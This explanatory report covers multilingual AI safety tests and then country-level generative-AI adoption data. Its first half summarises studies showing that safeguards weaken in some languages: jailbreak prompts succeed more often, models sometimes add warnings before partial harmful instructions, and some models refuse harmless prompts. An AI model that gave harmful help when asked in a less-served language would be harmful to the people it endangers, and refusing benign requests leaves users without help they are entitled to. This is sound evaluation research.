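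The two models handled jailbreaking prompts worst, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In most languages, they did best at protecting intellectual property. On privacy, both models scored lower in English than in other languages, about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points for the other. In Swahili, the models' scores differed by up to 31 points in a single category.

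In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Invented or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. When the models refused, they usually explained why or suggested something legal, though reviewers found this information better in English than in Farsi. Refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to be indirect, which the institutes attribute to politeness.

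These results are only indicative, because each language was tested in a single run and most had few reviewers. The Cantonese set, which showed no clear gap with English, was also much smaller, with about 150 prompts. Some prompts no longer served their purpose in a different country, such as one about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

### When AI judges and people disagree

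An AI judge can grade thousands of answers overnight in languages that nobody on the testing team speaks, but its grades don't always match those of human reviewers. In the joint test, the two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages.

The AI judge and human reviewers disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning and then went on to harmful content. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human reviewer thought the detail and tone encouraged the test.

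Errors like this can hide a safeguard gap. Suppose 15% of a model's answers are unacceptable in English and 25% in Japanese. If the AI judge catches 90% of the unacceptable answers in English but only 60% in Japanese, and never rejects an acceptable one, it will report rates of 13.5% and 15%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 1.5. The gap would shrink much less if the judge were equally lenient in both languages.

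Newer AI judges have this problem too. For *TukaBench*, a safety test in seven African languages, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers per language label answers as harmful, refused or off-target, then compared the majority label with labels from three AI judges. The table gives the percentage of answers on which the human majority label and the AI labels agreed.

| AI judge | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic | All |
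|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 62.6 | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 68.2 |

The newer judges did only slightly better overall, and all three did worst in Amharic. These figures look much worse than the joint test's, partly because there are three labels to choose from and an off-target answer is easy to confuse with a refusal.

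Automated testing is still useful for comparing two versions of a model in one language, since the judge's errors are likely to be similar for both. It is much weaker evidence that a model is as safe in Amharic as in English. A developer could have speakers grade a sample of answers in each language, then use the judge's error rates on those samples to correct its totals. This costs far less than grading every answer by hand, but the developer still has to find and pay speakers of each language.

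### Models that do worse in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, published by Zhang, Patel and colleagues in May 2026, tested 16 models on 315 prompts in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Most models ran at four randomness settings, making 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers. The paper describes all the models as closed, though DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters. Most of the 16 were small or cheap models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

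The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. It was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. The Grok models answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models more often gave their highest share of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

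The 22 configurations cover only 16 models, and a model behaves much the same at different settings, so the results are not fully independent. When the researchers counted each model once, 6 of the 16 were least safe in English. Only about 3% of DeepSeek's answers were unsafe overall, so its differences between languages were small in absolute terms.

A simple failure rate cannot show whether the model, the prompt or the language is to blame. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which exam designers use to tell a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The chance of a safe answer is

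P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general safety;
- δ, how much safer or less safe this model is in the given language than in English;
- β, the difficulty of the prompt in English;
- γ, the difficulty that the language adds to all prompts for all models;
- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language;
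- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

For a model with θ = 2 and a prompt with β = 0.5 and α = 1, the chance of a safe answer in English, where δ, γ and τ are all zero, is σ(1.5), or 82%. If δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.7 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(1.8 − 1.5), or 57%. The largest part of the drop comes from τ, the effect specific to this prompt in Swahili.

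The fitting program can estimate these numbers because every model answers the same prompts in every language. If most models do badly on a prompt in every language, the program raises β. If most models do worse in Swahili on most prompts, it raises γ, and if they do worse on only one prompt, it raises that prompt's τ. Without further constraints, the program couldn't distinguish a hard language from a set of prompts that all happen to be harder in that language. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages and kept their τ close to zero.

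The results suggest that much of Grok's weakness is general across languages. Its versions that answer without reasoning first had an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 across all configurations, and were slightly safer outside English. Prompt-specific problems were most common in Javanese and Swahili. After allowing for the general effect of each language, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17 to 27% in the other languages.

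Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few serious mistakes, such as translating "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car", produced extreme values. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI.

The method counts any refusal as safe, even when the prompt is harmless. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one asking how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing to answer that question is unhelpful, but it raises a model's safety score.

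### Large failures in African languages

Faruna (2026), published in *LSR* in March, reports much larger losses. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 prompts per language. The model refused about 90% of the prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers.

With 14 prompts, one answer changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. If the model refused 5 of 14 in Igala, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 16% to 61%. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop from English, but it could explain the ranking of the four African languages.

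The comparison has two more serious flaws. Faruna wrote the African-language prompts separately instead of translating the English ones, which were blunter, so the prompts differed in wording as well as language. The program that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I can't" and answers under 20 words, so it could count a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The study does describe four harmful answers, one in each African language, so at least some of the failures were real.

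Faruna also defines a measure of lost refusals, 1 − R_L/R_EN, where R_L is the refusal rate in the language tested and R_EN is the rate in English. For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. But Faruna reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates, and calculates the other three figures the same way. The formula would give slightly larger losses.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside small open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, a language of Ghana. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r_EN, is a direction that earlier research has linked to refusing. They calculated the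 same difference, r_L, for each African language and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

retained signal = 100% × (r_EN · r_L) / (r_EN · r_EN)

A value of 100% would mean the signal was as strong as in English, and a negative value means harmful prompts pushed the model in the opposite direction. Almost all results were below 10%. Results for the same language also varied between models, with Swahili at 27% in Llama and −7% in Mistral.

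These percentages are not refusal rates. A weak English signal might mean that a model does not recognise the harm, represents harm differently in Hausa, or barely understands Hausa. The researchers also estimated the chance that a model would begin its reply with one of several standard refusals, such as the Swahili "Samahani" ("sorry"), and got about 1%. But the models often repeated themselves, switched languages or produced broken text, which lowers the chance of any standard phrase. In at least one case, Mistral understood a harmful request in Swahili and complied in fluent Swahili, so confusion does not explain every failure.

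According to the study, developers do not train models of this size for safety in African languages. Its results are therefore better evidence about free models that a school or small company might run than about frontier models.

### Refusing a request and failing to understand it

A test needs at least three categories to tell safe behaviour from confusion: harmful answers, refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent answers. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these categories to compare 10 frontier models with 27 local models, each built or adapted for one country. It covers ten countries, each in one language, and none of the languages is low-resource. Each country has 450 harmful prompts based on local institutions and crimes.

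The frontier models almost never gave irrelevant answers, so when they avoided a harmful answer, they had nearly always refused. Many local models were different. CroissantLLM, a small French–English model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.0% of prompts, compared with an average of 47.1% for GPT-5.4, but it also scored close to random guessing on a general knowledge test. Of seven local models with unsafe rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than proper refusals.

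Among the local models, unsafe and irrelevant answers had a correlation of −0.81, partly because a single answer cannot be both. Still, a government that chose a local model for its low rate of harmful answers could end up with one that doesn't understand the question.

Akinode and colleagues applied the same idea to African languages, using newer models than Faruna did. The table shows results for plain requests in English and the average for six African languages.

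| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Off-target, English | Off-target, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
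| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, refusals fell by 15.4 points, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4 points. Nearly all the lost refusals turned into off-target answers. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and often disagreed with native speakers, so the 1.4-point rise in harmful answers could easily be an error. The rise in off-target answers is much larger and appears in almost every model.

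A model that misinterprets a prompt may give an off-target answer instead of a harmful one, but this is poor protection because it may disappear as models improve. On Amharic versions of prompts that people in Nigeria originally wrote in English, Grok 3 went off-target 50% of the time and gave harmful answers 13% of the time. Grok 4.3 went off-target 27% of the time, but its harmful answers rose to 18%. In the other African languages tested, the newer version gave fewer off-target answers and fewer harmful ones, so a model can get better at interpreting prompts without becoming less safe.

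### Why the results clash

Differences in grading explain a large part of the disagreement. Faruna counted every answer that was not a recognised refusal as compliance. Under that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance in TukaBench would rise from 24% in English to 46% in African languages, although about 2% of its answers were harmful in both. Some of the losses that Faruna found in the older Gemini 2.5 Flash probably come from this rule rather than from more harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by leaving out incoherent answers. They also checked Grok for signs of incomprehension, found them in only 2.2% of cases, and still saw more unsafe answers in English.

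Results also differed between models. Grok gave more harmful answers in English in both Zhang's study and TukaBench, although the two used different prompts, languages and AI judges. In TukaBench, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than twice as many harmful answers in African languages as in English. In XL-SafetyBench, average unsafe rates ranged across models from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3, but only from 34.5% to 57.0% across countries. Rates were lower for Hindi and Indonesian than for Spanish. Each country had its own prompts, however, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of language.

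The choice of prompts can change whether a model appears safer in English or in other languages. On TukaBench's directly translated prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers 2.0% of the time in English and 4.4% on average in the seven African languages. On the prompts written in Nigeria, the figures were 19.8% in English and 12.2% in the African languages. The researchers had removed prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which may have left prompts that were unusually hard in English. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeated their study with another set of prompts. As before, 22 of the 53 configurations were least safe in English, but this group now included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations.

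Language still matters, especially for cheaper models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of prompts in English, 11% when they were translated directly into Swahili and 58% in Yoruba. The AI judge disagrees with people on a third of answers, which might explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it. Zhang and colleagues found that some models are safer outside English, but they did not test Yoruba, Hausa or Igala. Swahili, one of their lowest-resource languages, is the best-resourced African language in TukaBench. Their finding therefore can't be extended to the languages in which Faruna found the biggest losses.

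Overall, the evidence supports the claim that models refuse less often in many African languages, mostly because they misunderstand more, and that some cheap models also give much more harmful help. It does not support a general rule that safeguards fail in low-resource languages.

### Warnings in ordinary conversations

Most people never ask a chatbot for help with a crime, but they may need a warning about something they haven't noticed. Choi and colleagues tested whether models give such warnings, using 100 everyday requests per country, each containing a detail that would cause offence or legal trouble there. In France, for example, a model should warn against giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift, because people there associate them with death.

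When the researchers asked directly about details that were problematic under local customs, the ten frontier models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time. When the detail was part of a larger task, they mentioned the problem only 49.9% of the time. The rate was 69.5% for the United States but 38.5% for Türkiye and 37.7% for India. For countries with non-European languages, the models noticed more of these problems when the request was in English. This suggests that they sometimes know about a local custom but fail to use that knowledge in the local language.

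Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, uses a sample of 309,815 anonymised real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. The sample covered three models and the 20 most common languages on Anthropic's chatbot site, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination. A program marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, the researchers reduced the values that tended to appear together to four scales.

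On a scale from deference (going along with what the user wants) to caution (which includes warning about risks), Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Differences between languages were larger on a scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and corrected details. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

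The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation in expressed values. The technology news site The Decoder points out that Anthropic also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the values, and could not fully rule out that language biased the labels. If the model labels polite Arabic as deferential, some of the difference between languages may come from the labelling, as in the refusal tests.

Anthropic doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable, since speakers of different languages may expect different manners. But a warmer tone in Hindi could be appropriate and still leave a user with fewer corrections to a bad plan. The study did not measure whether users made worse decisions as a result.

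## Country statistics: how far language explains low adoption

The adoption rate of generative AI, meaning the share of working-age people who use it, is much lower in countries where most people speak a low-resource language than in other countries. Most of these countries are also poor, and many of their people are offline. The first study to separate the effect of language from these other causes estimates it at about 2 percentage points, less than a fifth of the difference between the two groups. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on rough language labels and on adoption rates that Microsoft estimates indirectly.

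In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft's AI for Good lab compared 147 economies. They expected fewer people to adopt AI where models handle the local language badly, because it would be less useful there.

### How Microsoft estimates adoption

The adoption rates come from a method that the same lab described in a separate paper. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, started from telemetry, the anonymised usage records that Windows computers send to Microsoft. These show what share of users visit ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and similar services. The researchers then scaled this share up to the whole working-age population:

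adoption rate = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

Suppose 30% of Windows users in a country use AI, and the computer term is 0.2. Then 6% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones generate 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers there, the method assumes that 9% use AI on a phone. It adds the two and subtracts the expected overlap (6% of 9%, or about 0.5%), which gives an adoption rate of 14.5%.

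Most of that figure is an assumption, since the telemetry covers computers and not phones. The researchers also rescaled the computer term so that the country with the fewest computers per person gets 0.1 instead of a value near zero, because they thought the estimates for such countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. The method is therefore weakest in poor countries where people mainly use phones, and many low-resource languages are spoken there.

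### Comparing similar countries

To label the countries, Misra, Zamir and their co-authors first sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, using a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. They then had GPT-5 identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook. They counted a country as low-resource if that language was on neither the high- nor the mid-resource list, and put all other countries in the comparison group.

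In 2025 the average adoption rate was 9.9% in the low-resource group and 21.3% in the comparison group. This raw comparison sets Malawi against Norway, so the researchers controlled for GDP per person, access to electricity, access to the internet and the age of the population. From these they estimated the probability, p, that a country with such characteristics would be in the low-resource group. In the weighted analyses, each low-resource country counts once and each comparison country gets the weight

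w = p / (1 − p)

A poor country in the comparison group with p = 0.8 has a weight of 4, and a rich one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.11, so the poor country counts 36 times as much. The weighting makes the comparison group resemble the low-resource group in everything except language.

This weighting makes the comparison fairer but effectively leaves fewer countries to compare. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each country's weight. If 15 comparison countries had a weight of 4 and 85 had a weight of 0.11, the effective sample size would be 20 rather than 100. In the study, it was 21.1.

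The researchers estimated the effect of language in four ways:

| Method | Effect on adoption rate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, without weights | −1.88 | −3.77 to 0.01 |
| Weighted averages | −2.32 | −3.89 to −0.75 |
| Weighted averages with a regression correction | −1.69 | −3.48 to 0.09 |
| Weighted regression for percentages (main estimate) | −2.07 | −3.76 to −0.38 |

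Two of the four intervals barely include zero. The estimates are close together, but this is limited reassurance because they all use the same countries, labels and adoption rates, so an error in the data would affect all four.

### How much of the gap is due to language

The raw gap is 11.4 points (21.3 − 9.9). The main estimate of the language effect is 2.1 points, or 18% of the gap, with a confidence interval of 3% to 33%. The remaining nine points or so are associated with income, electricity, internet access and age.

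Misra and colleagues report the result as a shortfall of about 20%, which sounds larger than 2.1 percentage points. They divide 2.1 by the observed adoption rate of 10.0% (9.9% before rounding). But a shortfall is normally a share of the expected rate, which their model predicts would be 12.1% without the language disadvantage, and 2.1 divided by 12.1 is 17%. Neither percentage measures how much of the gap between the two groups of countries is explained by language.

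In a country with 10 million working-age people, the estimate means that about 1.0 million use AI instead of 1.2 million. At the comparison group's average of 21.3%, the country would have more than 2.1 million users. A government that wanted more people to use AI would therefore probably gain more from cheaper internet access than from better models in its language, though it could pursue both.

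### Doubtful labels and shared figures

A single label per country poorly describes places where people speak several languages. The study counts DR Congo and Benin as high-resource but Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French is an official language in all three. Paraguay counts as high-resource, although the researchers give Guarani, one of its two official languages, as an example of a low-resource language. The Philippines and South Africa count as low-resource, although many people in both can use AI in English.

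Such labels probably make the effect of language look smaller than it is. If the true effect is 3 points, but 30% of the weight in the comparison group falls on countries whose people are just as badly served, the estimated effect would be only 2.1 points. This is a serious possibility because the weighting favours comparison countries with low incomes and little internet access, which likely include DR Congo, Chad and Mali. The researchers do report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects.

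Microsoft also had too little adoption data for 36 of the 147 economies and used a regional average for them. Twelve West African countries share a rate of 8.7% for the first half of 2025. They include Benin, Mali and Nigeria, which the study labels high-resource, and Burkina Faso, Niger and Sierra Leone, which it labels low-resource. Because their rates are identical, comparing these twelve countries can't reveal an effect of language, however large it is.

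Differences between regions can also look like an effect of language. The East African average is 6.4%, and it covers Burundi, Somalia, Tanzania and Uganda, all labelled low-resource. That is 2.3 points below the West African average, a gap slightly larger than the whole estimated language effect, and any difference between the two regions could be the cause. Central Africa would instead make the language effect look smaller, because its average is only 7.0% even though Cameroon, Chad and DR Congo all count as high-resource.

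The 36 economies share only six adoption rates, but the study's confidence intervals are calculated as if there were 36 independent observations. The real uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the intervals show, and accounting for the shared rates might make the main estimate indistinguishable from zero.

### Other possible causes

Misra and colleagues conclude that language independently drives part of the gap. That conclusion requires controls for every other important difference between the two groups, and theirs leave out schooling and literacy. If people in countries with low-resource languages had 1.5 fewer years of schooling than people in otherwise similar countries, and each year of schooling raised the adoption rate by 0.7 points, schooling would account for about 1 point, half of the effect attributed to language. The researchers acknowledge that low literacy can keep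 people from using AI even where the official language is high-resource.

The study doesn't control for computer ownership either, although it uses the number of computers to calculate the adoption rate. If low-resource countries have fewer computers than other countries with the same income, their estimated AI use will be lower even if their people are just as interested in chatbots.

The study also does not measure how well AI works in each country. It shows that adoption is lower where the main language has little web text, possibly because models make more mistakes in that language. But people with little to read online in their own language may also spend less time on the internet generally. Microsoft could check this by testing whether the same countries lag in using search engines or office software. A similar gap there would suggest that the problem existed before AI.

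On the other hand, Windows users in a poor country are unusual. Many are probably students or office workers who can read English or French. Someone who speaks only Chichewa and owns only a phone is more likely to be put off by a model's poor Chichewa, but is missing from the telemetry. The study might therefore understate how much language affects adoption across the whole population.

### Use among people who are online

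*Measuring AI Diffusion* contains evidence that access matters more than language. Misra and colleagues took the 15 economies with the lowest internet use, among those with their own data, and divided each adoption rate by the share of people online. On average, 23% of connected people used AI, compared with 20% in the other economies. The rate was about 34% in Zambia, 33% in Pakistan and 26% in Côte d'Ivoire, all of which the language study labels low-resource, compared with 28% in Germany. They conclude that the main barrier in these countries is access, not a lack of demand.

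This is hard to reconcile with a large language effect, but people who are online in Zambia or Pakistan are likely to be richer, better educated and better at English than those who are not. As more people get online, the new users may depend more on local languages, and language could become a bigger obstacle.

Dividing by internet access can also give implausible results. By this calculation, 55% of connected people in Burundi use AI, compared with 46% in Norway. Burundi's figure is so high because it is an East African average divided by Burundi's own very low rate of internet access. The 15-country comparison leaves out such regional averages but still depends on the minimum value for computers and the assumptions about phones.

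### No measurable change from 2024 to 2025

If better models were removing the language barrier, the language effect should shrink over time. The main method's estimate rose from 1.2 points in 2024 to 2.1 points in 2025, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. After adjustment for the same controls, the change in adoption differed between the two groups by 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. That interval is consistent with no change in the language effect, but also with a change large enough to halve or nearly double it.

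One year was probably too short for a fair test. People need time to notice that a chatbot has improved, and many use cheap or free models, which still did badly in some African languages in late 2025. The large gains in Yoruba and Swahili that Anthropic reported in November 2026 came after the study. Repeating the study with 2026 data would be a much better test, especially if it used each language's measured capability gap instead of three broad labels.

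### Adoption in 2026

Microsoft has continued to publish adoption rates, grouping countries into the richer Global North and the poorer Global South. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Those for the second quarter of 2026 are from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September release.

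| Period | World | North | South | Gap (points) | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft describes the divide in AI use between North and South as widening. The gap did grow in percentage points, but it hardly changed in relative terms, because use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the year.

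Microsoft mainly blames unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and a lack of digital skills, and mentions access in local languages only in its conclusion. By its figures, 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter adoption rates by these shares gives 39% in the North and 32% in the South. If the South had the North's level of skills and the same 32% of skilled people used AI, its adoption rate would be about 22% instead of 15.4%, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 5. Language, price, income and all other factors would together account for those 5 points. This calculation is rough, since a lack of digital skills may itself be partly due to a lack of software and teaching in local languages.

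The gap between North and South is also a poor measure of the gap between languages. In the second half of 2025, adoption was 41.8% in Spain, 22.0% in Colombia, 17.8% in Mexico and 10.7% in Nicaragua, according to the country table in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). These countries share a language that models handle almost as well as English, yet Spain's rate is about four times Nicaragua's. Language is a weak guide to adoption even among rich countries. English is the best-served language, but the rate in the United States was 28.3%, well below Norway's 46.4%.

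### Better Korean, Japanese and Thai

The main evidence that better language performance raises adoption comes from Asia. Twelve of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 are Asian, led by South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Microsoft names better support for local languages as one of the main reasons for this growth. The table adds second-quarter figures for South Korea and Japan from IT之家 and for Thailand from RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that covered the same release.

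| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 57% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% | 48% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 10.7% | 12.4% | 13.4% | 47% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 25% |

Models improved in Korean. In its January report, Microsoft compared results on South Korea's university entrance exam, where GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Microsoft calls GPT-4o the turning point for Korean speakers and dates its release to all users to April 2025. That same month, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, made with ChatGPT's new image generator, spread across Korean social media and brought in millions of first-time users. People could enjoy these pictures without a model that was good at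 Korean, and country totals cannot separate users who came for the pictures from those who came for the better Korean.

The dates raise further doubts. GPT-4o was available in 2024, and Microsoft itself uses results for the model dated August 2024 to show progress in Japanese. The image generator was the new feature in spring 2025. South Korea's largest recorded rise, 6.4 points, came between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, after GPT-5 had reached the top score on the exam. People may have been slow to discover the improvement, but something else may also have contributed to the rise.

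Government policy is one possible explanation for the growth in South Korea's AI adoption. The country set up a national AI strategy committee in September 2025, announced more AI-focused schools and brought AI into public services. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, Microsoft's report gives several other explanations for growth across Asia, including long-term investment in digital infrastructure, national AI strategies and consumers who accept new technology quickly. Many of these changes came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

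In Japan's case, Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% on MMLU in Japanese and 70% in English, while GPT-4o scored about 80% and 89%. The gap fell from 20 points to 9, and GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within 2 points on a harder version of the test. Microsoft also notes that Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide. But new coding tools came out in the same period, and developers may have adopted them for reasons that had little to do with how well AI handles Japanese.

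Japan also had unusual room to grow. In the first half of 2025 its adoption rate was 16.7%, compared with 26.4% in Poland, where GDP per person is about a third lower. Japan was also slightly behind the Philippines, which the language study labels low-resource. A rich country so far below its peers might well have caught up without any improvement in AI's Japanese. If AI's poor Japanese did hold Japan back, the study's estimate of the language effect would be too low, because it counts Japanese as a high-resource language and its comparison group would therefore include people whom AI served badly.

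The evidence is weakest for Thailand. Microsoft supports its general claim with a knowledge test in 14 languages, which do not include Thai. Thailand's growth also looks less impressive in percentage points. Its adoption rate rose by 4.3 points over the year, compared with 3.7 for the world, and at 13.4% it is still below the average for the Global South.

Growth in adoption elsewhere does not follow improvements in language very closely. Models had been getting much better at Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, but India, Bangladesh and Kenya are not among the 15 economies where adoption grew fastest. Kenya's adoption rate rose only from 7.8% to 8.1% during 2025. El Salvador is among the 15, with growth of 26%, although models had little room to improve in Spanish. Misra and colleagues estimate that use in China more than doubled after the free chatbot DeepSeek launched a new model in January 2025,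 which suggests that price and availability can matter a great deal even where models already handle the language well.

Better language performance may still have helped in South Korea and Japan, perhaps a lot. Both have fast internet, widespread smartphones and people who can afford subscriptions, so models' weakness in Korean and Japanese may have been one of the few remaining obstacles to adoption. A much better Swahili model doesn't help someone in Kenya who has no internet connection. Microsoft calls South Korea's experience an encouraging signal for countries with less-represented languages, while acknowledging that Korean is not low-resource. Countries that already have good access can reasonably hope for similar gains, but South Korea's experience is a poor basis for forecasting adoption in Chad or Malawi.

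### Other measures of use by country

The World Bank's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) instead ranks economies by visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user. Its results broadly match Microsoft's for countries such as Singapore and Canada, but it puts Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top. According to Misra and colleagues, a few heavy users can distort the result in such small populations. The measure also leaves out people who are offline. This makes it less useful for describing a whole country but in principle better for studying language, because lack of internet access cannot then hide language's effect.

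Relative interest in "ChatGPT" on Google Search was exceptionally high in Sri Lanka, Pakistan, Nepal, Peru and Panama. The language study labels the first two low-resource, so a low-resource language does not stop people from being curious about AI. But searches are weak evidence of whether people kept using the chatbot, or in which language.

Recent World Bank publications treat language as one obstacle among several. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supplies, connections, data, skills, management and institutions as constraints, and recommends cheap tools adapted to local languages as part of the remedy. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) favours tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. If such services spread, Microsoft's figures will become less reliable for the countries that use them, because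 data from Windows computers will not include a farmer who phones an AI advice line in Hausa.

OpenAI and Anthropic could test the effect of language more directly, because they can see which language people write in. They could compare how often people in the same country return after a conversation in English and after one in a local language. A country's adoption rate doesn't separate these groups, so someone in Lagos who has given up on using ChatGPT in Yoruba and writes in English is still counted as an AI user.

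## Chat records and field trials: which languages people use with AI

Chat records from 2024 show that regular users of one large chatbot in Africa and Asia wrote in English more often than the number of English speakers there would suggest, and African languages were almost absent. Languages other than English have since become more common. People have also readily adopted services that answer in local languages, but field trials of these services changed too many things at once to show how much language mattered.

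### English on Copilot in 2024

Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They drew up to 250 random users from each country and up to 20 conversations from each user. To focus on repeat users, they left out anyone with fewer than five conversations. The final sample had 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations from 227 countries and territories. They identified the language of each conversation with a program that recognises 1,665 languages.

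The researchers compared the share of each country's users who mostly wrote in English with the estimated share of its people who know English. The first share was generally lower in Europe and the Americas, presumably because many people who know English still prefer to write in Polish or Spanish. It was generally higher in Africa, Asia and Oceania. Some of that excess would probably appear even if Copilot had handled every language equally well, because people who regularly used a chatbot in 2024 were probably better educated than others in their country and so more likely to know English.

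To see whether quality played a part, Daepp and Slaughter plotted each language's use on Copilot against the average score of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a harder, multilingual version of MMLU. Below a score of about 65, use was flat and generally less than a hundredth of English use. Above 65, it tended to rise with the score. African languages hardly appeared in the conversations.

| Region | Languages scored | Average score on MMLU-ProX |
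|---|---|---|
| Americas and Europe | 12 | 64.6 |
| Asia and Oceania | 12 | 58.1 |
| Africa | 5 | 41.3 |
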